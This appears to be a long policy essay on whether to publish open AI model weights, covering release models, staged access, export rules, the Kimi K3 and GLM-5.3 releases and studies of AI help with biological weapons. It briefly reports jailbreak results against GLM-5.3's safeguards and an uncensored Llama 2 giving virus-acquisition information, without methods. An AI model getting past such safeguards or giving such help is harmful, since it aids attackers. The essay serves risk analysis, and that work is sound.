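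Commey weights each group's gain in capability by the harm or protection it produces, then adds a penalty because release is permanent. If we ignore permanence and assume that a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated attackers' hands, the one-year figures favor release only if a unit does less than about half as much harm in opportunistic attackers' hands as in sophisticated attackers' hands (0.61 − 0.14 = 0.47). Two people who agree about the danger from states and criminal gangs could therefore still disagree about release because one of them worries more about lone attackers.

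### When release overtakes control

Commey also works out how quickly sophisticated attackers would have to find substitutes before open release did more good than controlled access. In the simplest version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, faster substitution always strengthens the case for release, because withholding prevents less of the harm these attackers do.

To find the threshold, start with the case most favourable to control, in which sophisticated attackers would never find a substitute. Take control's overall advantage over release in that case, and divide it by the total harm that control prevents by keeping the model from those attackers for good. Call the result θ. If θ lies between 0 and 1, release overtakes control once the attackers' rate passes

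λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

where ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts future harms and benefits. Commey's illustrative value for ρ is 0.35 a year. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.35 a year, so release is better if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15 a year, and release is better only if their average wait is under four months.

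If θ is above 1 or below 0, sophisticated attackers' access to a substitute doesn't change which option is better. Above 1, control is better even if these attackers can get a substitute immediately, because opportunistic misuse and the permanence of release outweigh its benefits. Below 0, release is better even if they would never find a substitute, because its other benefits are so large.

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. In a fuller version of the model, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with ordinary safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of them, and controlled access was best in 18.3%. In most of the rest, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the input ranges. Controlled access was best in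 only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

In Commey's results, the number of opportunistic attackers and the harm they do matter more than the speed of sophisticated attackers. Controlled access was the better policy in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It was better in 25.3% of combinations where sophisticated attackers were slowest and 12.9% where they were fastest. Much of the public argument is instead about whether China or a criminal gang could get a model anyway.

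Nobody has measured that harm. It is one of six missing quantities that Commey lists, along with how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders take to find a substitute, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The lag between release dates can't substitute for these measurements, because having the weights isn't the same as being able to use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital or a lone attacker would have to rent access from a company that hosts it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. For somebody working alone at home, the delay may be closer to a year than to four months.

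Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, and acknowledges that this rules out shocks that affect everyone together. The assumption is reasonable for theft but not for rival releases, because when Z.ai publishes a model, intelligence agencies, hospitals and extremists can all download it on the same day. If a rival is going to publish a comparable model in five months, release adds the full amount to opportunistic attackers for five months and roughly nothing after that. The last column of the table applies only if every other developer holds back too.

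### Different attackers in biology and cyber

In biology, opportunistic attackers matter most if, as Esvelt expects, the people who would start a pandemic are extremists rather than states. An open model would help defenders somewhat, but vaccine researchers could use a hosted one with verified access. θ is therefore probably above 1 for the first model able to coach an amateur. Withholding that model would be right even if every intelligence agency already had a copy, and withholding would remain effective until somebody published an equivalent.

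The comparison between sophisticated attackers and defenders matters more in cyber. States and organised criminals can do the most damage, and they have the best chance of finding substitutes for a withheld model. Almost every organisation is a defender, and many have no privileged access to closed models. Opportunistic attackers may not need the newest abilities. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter article for security staff, argues that they don't really need zero-days (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) because years-old flaws still let them in.

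That could change quickly. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI as soon as it can carry out an entire attack for them. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, which suggests that open models are getting close, at least against small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. If so, opportunistic attackers will matter more in cyber as well, and the case for release will weaken.

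### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose several developers have equally dangerous models and each decides alone whether to release its own. A single release gives everyone the same dangerous capabilities, so the outcome depends on the developer with the most favourable view of release, even if all the others think it reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every developer is careful and unselfish, because their estimates of a release's value will vary and the highest is the most likely to be too high.

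Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing a model would do more good than harm. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). With ten developers, it is 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the whole group would decide. A developer that favours publishing, and sees competent rivals holding back similar models, should treat their restraint as evidence that it is mistaken. This evidence is weaker among AI companies, because a company that sells access has a commercial reason to keep its weights closed whatever the danger. Commey notes that incentives can distort decisions in either direction. Restricting a model protects subscription revenue. Publishing it can undercut a competitor's product while the harm from misuse falls on other people, so the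 developer that decides for everyone may be the one with the most to gain.

The same arithmetic limits the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. If four other developers each have a 10% chance of publishing, there is a 66% chance that none will, in which case the fifth developer's restraint keeps the dangerous ability out of public hands. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that none will publish falls to 6%. The excuse is reasonable when a rival's release is nearly certain and will come soon, as is probably the case for general coding ability. It is much less convincing for a dangerous ability in biology that most developers might be willing to withhold. It can also be self-fulfilling, since five developers who all expect the others to publish have little reason to hold back.

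Giving every company or regulator a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one would decide for everyone, and a single mistaken objection could keep a useful model closed.

### What governments can do

A government can prevent the unilateralist's curse among its own developers by setting one rule for all of them. But the leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, while much of the debate about restricting open weights takes place in Washington and Brussels.

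The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of their duties under Article 53. But Constantin reports that the exemption doesn't apply to models that carry systemic risk, so a frontier developer can't escape those duties by publishing its weights. The Act presumes systemic risk in a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. This threshold could miss capable open models. The data behind Edwards and Emberson's estimate put Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Developers of presumed or designated models have to assess and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't ban them from publishing the weights.

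The US government has mostly encouraged open weights. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan supports open models, wider access to computing power, and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly covers only closed ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Commey points out that American support for open models can help defenders at home while speeding up the spread of substitutes abroad.

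American export controls do little to restrict published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but open-weight models were exempt, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the exemption, which covered any model whose weights were already "published", so a developer could avoid the control by publishing the weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would have been porous anyway, and that governments should decide how each model may be released according to its risks.

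A closed model is easier to control than foreign open weights, though the law is unsettled even for closed models. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models treated giving a foreigner access as an export. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic shut out every customer because it couldn't check nationalities in real time. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as releasing the technology to them. Even if American law covered an open-weight model that a Chinese company had trained on American chips, no regulator could switch off or retrieve the copies.

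Controlling chip exports gives the United States more influence, but only over future models. Commey writes that chip controls may slow the training of new substitutes but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. In January 2026 the US government loosened these controls by considering exports to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case for eligible buyers, instead of presuming it would refuse them. If those chips help Chinese developers catch up, withholding an American model will delay access to similar capabilities for less time.

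China could do much more about Chinese weights, but it has mostly encouraged their spread. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for cross-border open-source communities. Commey explains that under China's 2023 rules, companies offering AI services to the Chinese public have duties on content, data and privacy, and some must complete security assessments. But those rules give officials no way to recall copies held abroad. If China required developers to get a licence before publishing weights, officials would have a chance to block a particularly dangerous model before it went online.

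The United States and China could each bar their own developers from publishing models that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, without restricting other releases. They wouldn't need to agree about open weights in general to do this. The rule would cover nearly all the developers now able to build such a model, and neither country would lose an advantage over the other by following it.

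## How much should irreversibility count, and does staged release answer it?

A developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back one it has published. Few people dispute this, and it favours some caution, but it is harder to say how much. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they asked how to judge projects that would permanently alter the environment before anyone knew how serious the damage would be.

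### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in some important cases this uncertainty lowers a project's net benefits, and that an efficient policy would then usually restrict the project to some extent. People who wait before flooding a valley can use what they learn in the meantime to decide whether to go ahead, whereas new information is of little use once the valley is flooded. Simply multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results misses this advantage of waiting, which economists call option value (or quasi-option value). According to the OECD, it arises only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

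Suppose, for illustration, that making a model's weights public would bring 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case misuse would also do 7.5 units of harm in each period the weights are public. On average, a period with public weights is worth 1 − 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.25, so publishing now is worth 0.5. If the developer waits, the public gets nothing in the first period. But if the developer learns in that time whether the model is dangerous, it can publish only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average.

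| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wait, learn, then publish only if safe | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, measure option value as the value of waiting with the new information minus the value of waiting without it. Here that difference is 0.65. Someone who ignored it would compare 0.5 for publishing with 0.25 for waiting, and would publish.

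Fisher and Hanemann were correcting another economist, who had confused option value with the overall case for waiting. Option value is never negative, but the benefits of going ahead can still outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 10%, publishing now would be worth 1.85 and waiting 0.99.

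They also warn against counting option value twice. A proper comparison of publishing now with waiting to learn already includes it, so analysts shouldn't subtract a further penalty just because publishing is permanent. Commey's model of withholding does include a separate penalty, but only for lasting losses that the rest of the model leaves out.

In the two-period example, waiting is better if the chance of danger is above about 7%. Above about 13%, publishing now would do more harm than good on average, so option value changes the decision only between 7% and 13%. The range widens if people will use the model for longer. With ten periods instead of two, and still only one needed to learn whether the model is dangerous, waiting is better than publishing now whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1.5%. Irreversibility should therefore count for a lot when a developer can learn quickly about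 a danger that would last for years, and for much less when learning would take up most of the model's useful life.

### When a rival may publish anyway

Now suppose that, with probability s, a rival will publish an equivalent model in the second period, whether or not it is dangerous. The second period is then worth 0.25 even if the first developer holds back, so waiting is worth

0.9 − 0.65s

and beats publishing now only while s is below about 0.62.

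A rival's release does damage only if the model is dangerous, so what matters is the chance that a rival would publish a dangerous model. The first developer may be able to lower that chance by telling rivals and governments about alarming test results, which is a good reason not to keep them secret.

The threshold also depends on how long the developer needs to settle the question. If equivalent open models appeared at random, after 5.5 months on average (the middle of AISI's range for hacking), the chance that one had arrived would pass 0.62 after just over five months. At least with the numbers used here, a developer that needed only a few weeks would benefit from waiting, while one that needed a year would gain much less.

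None of this justifies releasing a model that would do net harm on average. For such a model, waiting is better even if a rival is certain to publish in the second period, because waiting avoids the harm in the first.

### What a developer can learn without publishing

The example optimistically assumes that the developer will learn by waiting whether the model is dangerous. If its tests caught only 70% of dangerous models (and never flagged a safe one), waiting would be worth less, and would be better than publishing at once only if s were below about 0.45. If the tests caught fewer than about 38% of dangerous models, the developer should publish at once even without a rival. Better testing and slower rivals can therefore partly substitute for each other.

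Fisher and Hanemann also point out that if people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead, at least on a small scale, becomes stronger. Biologists can study the plants in a wild area without anyone building there, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough oil to sell.

Learning before release and learning from release both matter for open weights. Tests like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss can show a developer, before release, how dangerous its model could become, but not how many people would try to misuse it or how well defenders would cope. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust Meta's strategy if harmful examples appear relies on learning from release.

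Releasing weights differs from drilling for oil because an exploratory well is small and the company can plug it. A developer can't publish a model's weights on a small scale, since the first person to download them can copy them for everyone else. The developer can get some of the information a release would provide more safely, for example by publishing a weaker model first, watching what people do with a rival's model, or running a hosted service. Misuse of a hosted service is only a rough guide to what people would do with the weights, but the developer can shut the service down.

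### Dangers that grow and dangers that fade

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Reversibility depends on how far an action's effects would fade if left alone and how far people could undo them if they tried. Nobody can undo the publication of weights, but its effects may fade as newer models replace old ones, or grow as people keep improving the models they have downloaded.

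Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows how quickly that can happen. The company announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2's weights. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the new model, reports that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 did more than twice as well at turning software flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai writes that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Even a careful test of GLM-5.2 at release could therefore have underestimated what a capable team could make of it two months later.

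*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai trained the model in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces. Its staff could not build enough of them, so Z.ai used AI agents to build more, and a separate agent to check that the tasks were solvable and grade the results. Most people, including a lone extremist, could not have done this, but a state or a large company could have.

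Other changes make a model easier to use without making it more capable. Compression, for example, lets people run a model on less hardware, usually with some loss of quality. About nine days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. So a model that only well-equipped organisations can run on the first day may reach many more people later.

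If the danger in the example doubled in the second period, from 7.5 to 15, publishing now would be worth −0.25 instead of 0.5. A developer that tests only today's version would miss this increase. The safety margin Tse and colleagues recommend should probably be large, since even Z.ai misjudged how capable its own training would make GLM-5.3.

Fading has the opposite effect. If the danger disappeared after the first period, publishing now would be worth 1.25 and waiting only 1. Fading is most plausible for hacking. Once defenders have searched their software with better models and patched what they found, an old model will find fewer holes that are still open. Fading is much less plausible for biology. A newer model doesn't make an old one's instructions for growing a virus less dangerous, so the danger fades only if something like DNA screening or vaccines improves.

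The benefits fade too, so a developer that waits gives up some of them. A model that would have been among the best available in June may interest few people by December. According to the forum post, delay can also mean missing an important opportunity. An open model that helps software maintainers find flaws is most useful before attackers have something similar.

### Lasting losses from withholding

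Waiting can also cause harm that nobody can undo. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in only one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. If hackers steal a hospital's patient records because it had no model to check its systems, the patients can't get their privacy back. It is also hard to take power back from a company that has used years of exclusive access to entrench itself.

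Commey allows for one-time losses of this kind when a company keeps control, such as an attack on the provider, a failure that hits all its customers at once, or political capture of the service. The paper's main example sets these losses at zero. Supporters of withholding seldom discuss them, but varying them had a large effect. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of combinations where the losses were low and 12.7% where they were high.

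Releasing weights is still harder to reverse than withholding them. A developer that withholds a model can release it later, and although some harms of waiting are permanent, a delay of a few months seldom does as much damage as a pandemic. The risk of entrenched power comes mainly from years of exclusive control. These harms are a good argument against never publishing strong models, but a much weaker one against testing them for a few months first. Cyber defence is a partial exception, because defenders may be under attack by people who already have a similar model.

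### Releasing in stages

Instead of publishing a model's weights immediately or withholding the model, developers can widen access in stages, often starting with defenders and possibly ending with published weights.

In the two-period example, suppose the developer offers hosted access during the first period, which provides half the benefit of public weights and prevents all misuse. In the second period, the developer publishes the model if it is safe and keeps it hosted if it is dangerous. If nobody else publishes, this staged plan is worth 0.5 in the first period and 0.95 in the second, for a total of 1.45. If a rival is certain to publish in the second period, the plan is worth 0.75, still more than the 0.5 from publishing now. Even with a certain rival, staging remains better as long as the host prevents more than two-thirds of the harm that public weights would cause in the first period.

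Staged release is a much better answer to irreversibility than waiting, because the public gets some of the benefit while the developer learns. It works less well for users who need the weights themselves, such as a clinic that can't send its patients' records elsewhere.

The usual example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it published smaller versions first and released the largest model's weights 264 days after the announcement. None of these releases could be undone, but the early ones involved weaker models, so OpenAI could learn from real use before taking the biggest risk. This was closer to a small trial than most later releases have been. But GPT-2 is feeble by today's standards, so its uneventful release is little evidence of whether the method would work for a dangerous model.

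Thinking Machines proposes staging a release by who has access and what they can do, rather than by model size. Selected defenders would first use the model through a hosted service to find and fix weaknesses, much as security researchers privately warn a software company before they announce a flaw. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it to build protective tools, and the company cites the winners of a US government competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities. Vetted safety researchers could examine the model's internal workings, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

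The company says it would move to each new stage only if the evidence about the model and society's defences supported it, so publication isn't automatic. A model that is too risky today might become acceptable later. But the company admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence would justify each step, what should stop the process or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those rules, a developer under commercial pressure can easily treat the passing of time as evidence of safety.

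Monitoring is also limited because a careful terrorist may avoid a service that keeps records, or wait until the weights are public. A period of hosted access without incident shows that the safeguards are holding up against people who try to misuse the service, but it is little evidence about those who haven't tried.

Özcan and colleagues suggest tiers of access based on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, as already happens with sensitive medical data in collections like the UK Biobank. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead work on the thresholds and tests.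 They accept that some future models may not fit any safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The sandbox is safer than the restricted download because every downloaded copy is another chance for a leak. If 50 institutions held a model's weights and each had a 1% chance per year of leaking them, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one leak each year. One leak could amount to a public release. Medical databases can leak too, but stolen health records don't help anyone start an epidemic. If a model could help someone do that, hosted access or a sandbox seems preferable even for trusted researchers.

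### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 had short gaps between the announcement and the publication of the weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the two, on 16 July, opened hosted access immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Commey, who records these dates, gives no safety reason for the gap. Moonshot did not give defenders access first, so they had no head start on attackers who could use the hosted service. The gap did delay anyone who needed the weights to get around Moonshot's safeguards.

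Z.ai described its delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights as a safety measure. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August that Z.ai would publish the model in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. A small group of launch partners would get the model first, and only verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay open weights before. Z.ai also promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access for defensive work.

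The company published the weights on 28 August. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company had added the two weeks for a full safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. That might include a large cloud company, but it doesn't cover a small criminal group, which would probably ignore the licence anyway.

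Z.ai deserves some credit for the delay. It acknowledged a danger in its product, gave some defenders early access and set a precedent that other Chinese developers can follow. But the two-week delay looks more like a final check than a staged release in Thinking Machines' sense. Z.ai had already announced roughly when it would publish, and the public accounts mention no result that would have made it stop. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through subscriptions from $18 a month before the weights were published, so the early users soon included ordinary customers as well as defenders.

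Outside checks came too late to affect the decision. CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques had got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Z.ai had itself acknowledged in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that it can't control how people use or modify the model once the weights are public. Z.ai could therefore limit the most sensitive functions to verified users on its own service, but it couldn't enforce that rule on people who downloaded the model.

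OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software. Unlike Z.ai, they haven't promised to publish the weights afterwards. That gives defenders more time, but it excludes any defenders the companies don't approve.

### Will defenders be ready in time?

Early access helps defenders only if they put protection in place before sophisticated attackers get a comparable model and before the weights become public. Commey has a formula for the chance of this:

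chance of a head start = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

μ is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders finish putting protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part of the formula is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

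Commey's main example sets μ at 2.5, so defenders take 4.8 months on average. If λ is 2.2, attackers take about 5.5 months. Defenders then have about a 9% chance of finishing first in a two-week window and a 48% chance in a six-month one. The table compares this case with one that uses Commey's own, slower rate for attackers and one in which defenders need only two weeks on average.

| Window | μ = 2.5, λ = 2.2 | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 (slower attackers) | μ = 26, λ = 2.2 (much faster defenders) |
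|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 7% | 53% |
| 2 weeks | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| 3 months | 37% | 42% | 92% |
| 6 months | 48% | 60% | 92% |
| No limit | 53% | 72% | 92% |

These rates are all illustrative. The 2.2 comes from the middle of AISI's range, and a lag between release dates doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to acquire a model.

Uncertainty about the attackers hardly affects the result for a very short window, though, because few of them would find a substitute in two weeks at either rate. The defenders' speed matters far more. In two weeks, a well-staffed software project may be able to fix a flaw that a model has already found and explained, but hospitals and town councils won't have time to install the fix if they normally take months.

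The formula also makes staged release look better than it is in some ways. It follows one typical group of defenders, so a 48% chance doesn't mean that 48% of vulnerable systems would be safe. It also leaves out patches that don't work, organisations that install them late and leaks from the partners who get early access. In Commey's main example, the best window was 1.72 years, much longer than either Chinese developer allowed. Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

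Commey advises tying publication to what defenders have achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of to a fixed date. That would have improved Z.ai's plan. Before the first stage, a developer could announce which software its partners must check and what share of the serious flaws they must fix, then report the results before it publishes the model. It would also need to say what it would do if a rival released an equivalent model first, since waiting for every patch could leave everyone outside the programme without a model that attackers already had.

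In biology, new defences probably take too long to develop for a head start of months to help much. If a new defence took five years on average (μ = 0.2) and λ stayed at 2.2, defenders would have a 6% chance of finishing first with a six-month window, and 8% even with an unlimited one. A developer whose model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus should therefore be prepared to stop at verified hosted access.

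## How much would open weights help someone make a biological weapon?

Since 2023, researchers have used exams, planning exercises and, in a few cases, laboratory work to test whether AI models bring an amateur closer to making a biological weapon. The models do very well on the exams. In the largest laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 helped novices much less than the exam results would lead one to expect, but the strongest open-weight models are now about a year newer than most of the models in that trial.

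### What an attacker has to do

An attacker has to choose a disease agent, obtain it or the materials to make it, produce it in a form that works, and release it, all without alerting the authorities. A chatbot can help with choosing and planning, which mostly require information. How much it helps with laboratory work is less clear.

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and struggle to put into words. An experienced biologist can see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, or guess why a procedure failed. A beginner following the same instructions may not notice that anything is wrong. If lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, a model trained on the whole scientific literature could still leave its user unable to do the laboratory work.

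*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that building a biological weapon requires hands-on experience, which may create a false sense of security. It describes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can succeed at demanding practical work. It is weaker evidence about viruses, which need living cells to grow in, and we can't tell from one success how many other people tried and failed.

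### Two early exercises

The 2023 exercise by Esvelt's group mainly tested Llama 2's refusals, by comparing the model with and without them. The version without refusals gave some volunteers nearly all the key information on how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. This was good evidence that refusals offer little protection once people can alter the weights. But the exercise was poor evidence of how much the model added to what was already public, because no group worked with the internet alone. Scientists had already described the virus in published papers, so a patient volunteer with a search engine might have found much the same material.

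*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared people who had a chatbot with an internet-only group. The 36 participants, a mix of experts, students and novices, posed as attackers and wrote plans. Having a chatbot made no significant difference to their scores, which were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another. Novices' plans had major flaws with or without a chatbot. But participants said the models' refusals got in the way, so the study is a poor guide to an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

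Both exercises are now mainly of historical interest, since the models involved were far weaker than today's.

### Better than the experts on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues at SecureBio published in 2025, covers practical problems that virologists run into in the laboratory but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 attempts on questions with four statements and once in 1,024 on questions with ten.

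Expert virologists answered about 22% of the questions correctly, even though they could use the internet and the questions were in their own fields. The leading model of early 2025 scored higher than 94% of them. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

A model's own score doesn't show what a person can do with the model. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues therefore gave this test and seven others to novices. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computer task each. Participants with AI access could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3,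 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31% for experts. The largest gain in percentage points was on a DNA design task, from 16.7% to 77.8%.

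The comparison with experts probably makes the novices look somewhat better than they are, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The experts still outscored the novices on a test of general molecular biology. AI didn't help on one long virology task, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Only part of the study used random assignment.

The models usually scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, for instance, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Some novices evidently ignored good answers or asked the wrong questions. This gap may shrink as people get more used to working with AI, even if the models don't improve.

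Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion seems too strong, since people may not mention a refusal they worked around, and questions that avoid explicitly hazardous material may not trigger many refusals.

### A trial in a real laboratory

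*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far on whether this advantage carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, although half were studying or had studied a biological science. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

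Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Using a harmless virus, they worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

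The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference on this measure.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

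Small gains at successive stages can multiply into a large one. If each of the three core tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, nearly three times as many people should have completed all three (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). The trial's 95% range for that increase ends at 2.62 times, so compounding on that scale looks unlikely for these models, though it remains possible because only nine people completed all three tasks.

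So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside experts and skilled forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%. People who expected AI to turn novices into competent virologists were wrong about that generation of models, at least over eight weeks.

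Five near-beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks using the internet, without AI or a teacher. They were still a long way from being able to make a weapon, because they worked on simplified, separate tasks in a stocked laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, set up equipment or combine the steps into one project. But the need for hands-on skill is evidently not an absolute barrier, and some of the danger existed before chatbots.

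### Why exams and laboratories disagree

The two 2026 studies most likely got different results because the exams cover only part of the work. An expert who writes an exam question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and put them in technical language. A novice in the lab has to do all of that alone and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Both studies tested models of about the same age, so the difference doesn't come from one team having much better AI.

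Hong and colleagues saw signs of this. The models often gave wrong answers when they were asked to recommend specific materials, and participants struggled to get better ones. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching somebody do it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

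Better models could remove some of these obstacles, for example by giving fewer wrong answers or by watching through a camera and correcting the user. The trial's results therefore reflect the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate.

It may also be a mistake to focus on novices. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who were asked to plan a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. Trained biologists can spot wrong answers and already have the hands-on skills that novices lack. There are far fewer of them, but Esvelt estimates that 30,000 people can assemble a virus, which suggests there are enough to matter. The published laboratory trials have tested only novices.

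### The open models of 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, has the widest comparison of current open-weight models, testing the company's newly released first model, Beam, and 12 others on SecureBio's tests. Reflection has an interest in showing that Beam is no more dangerous than its rivals, but little reason to exaggerate how well all 13 models perform.

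| Test | Experts | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
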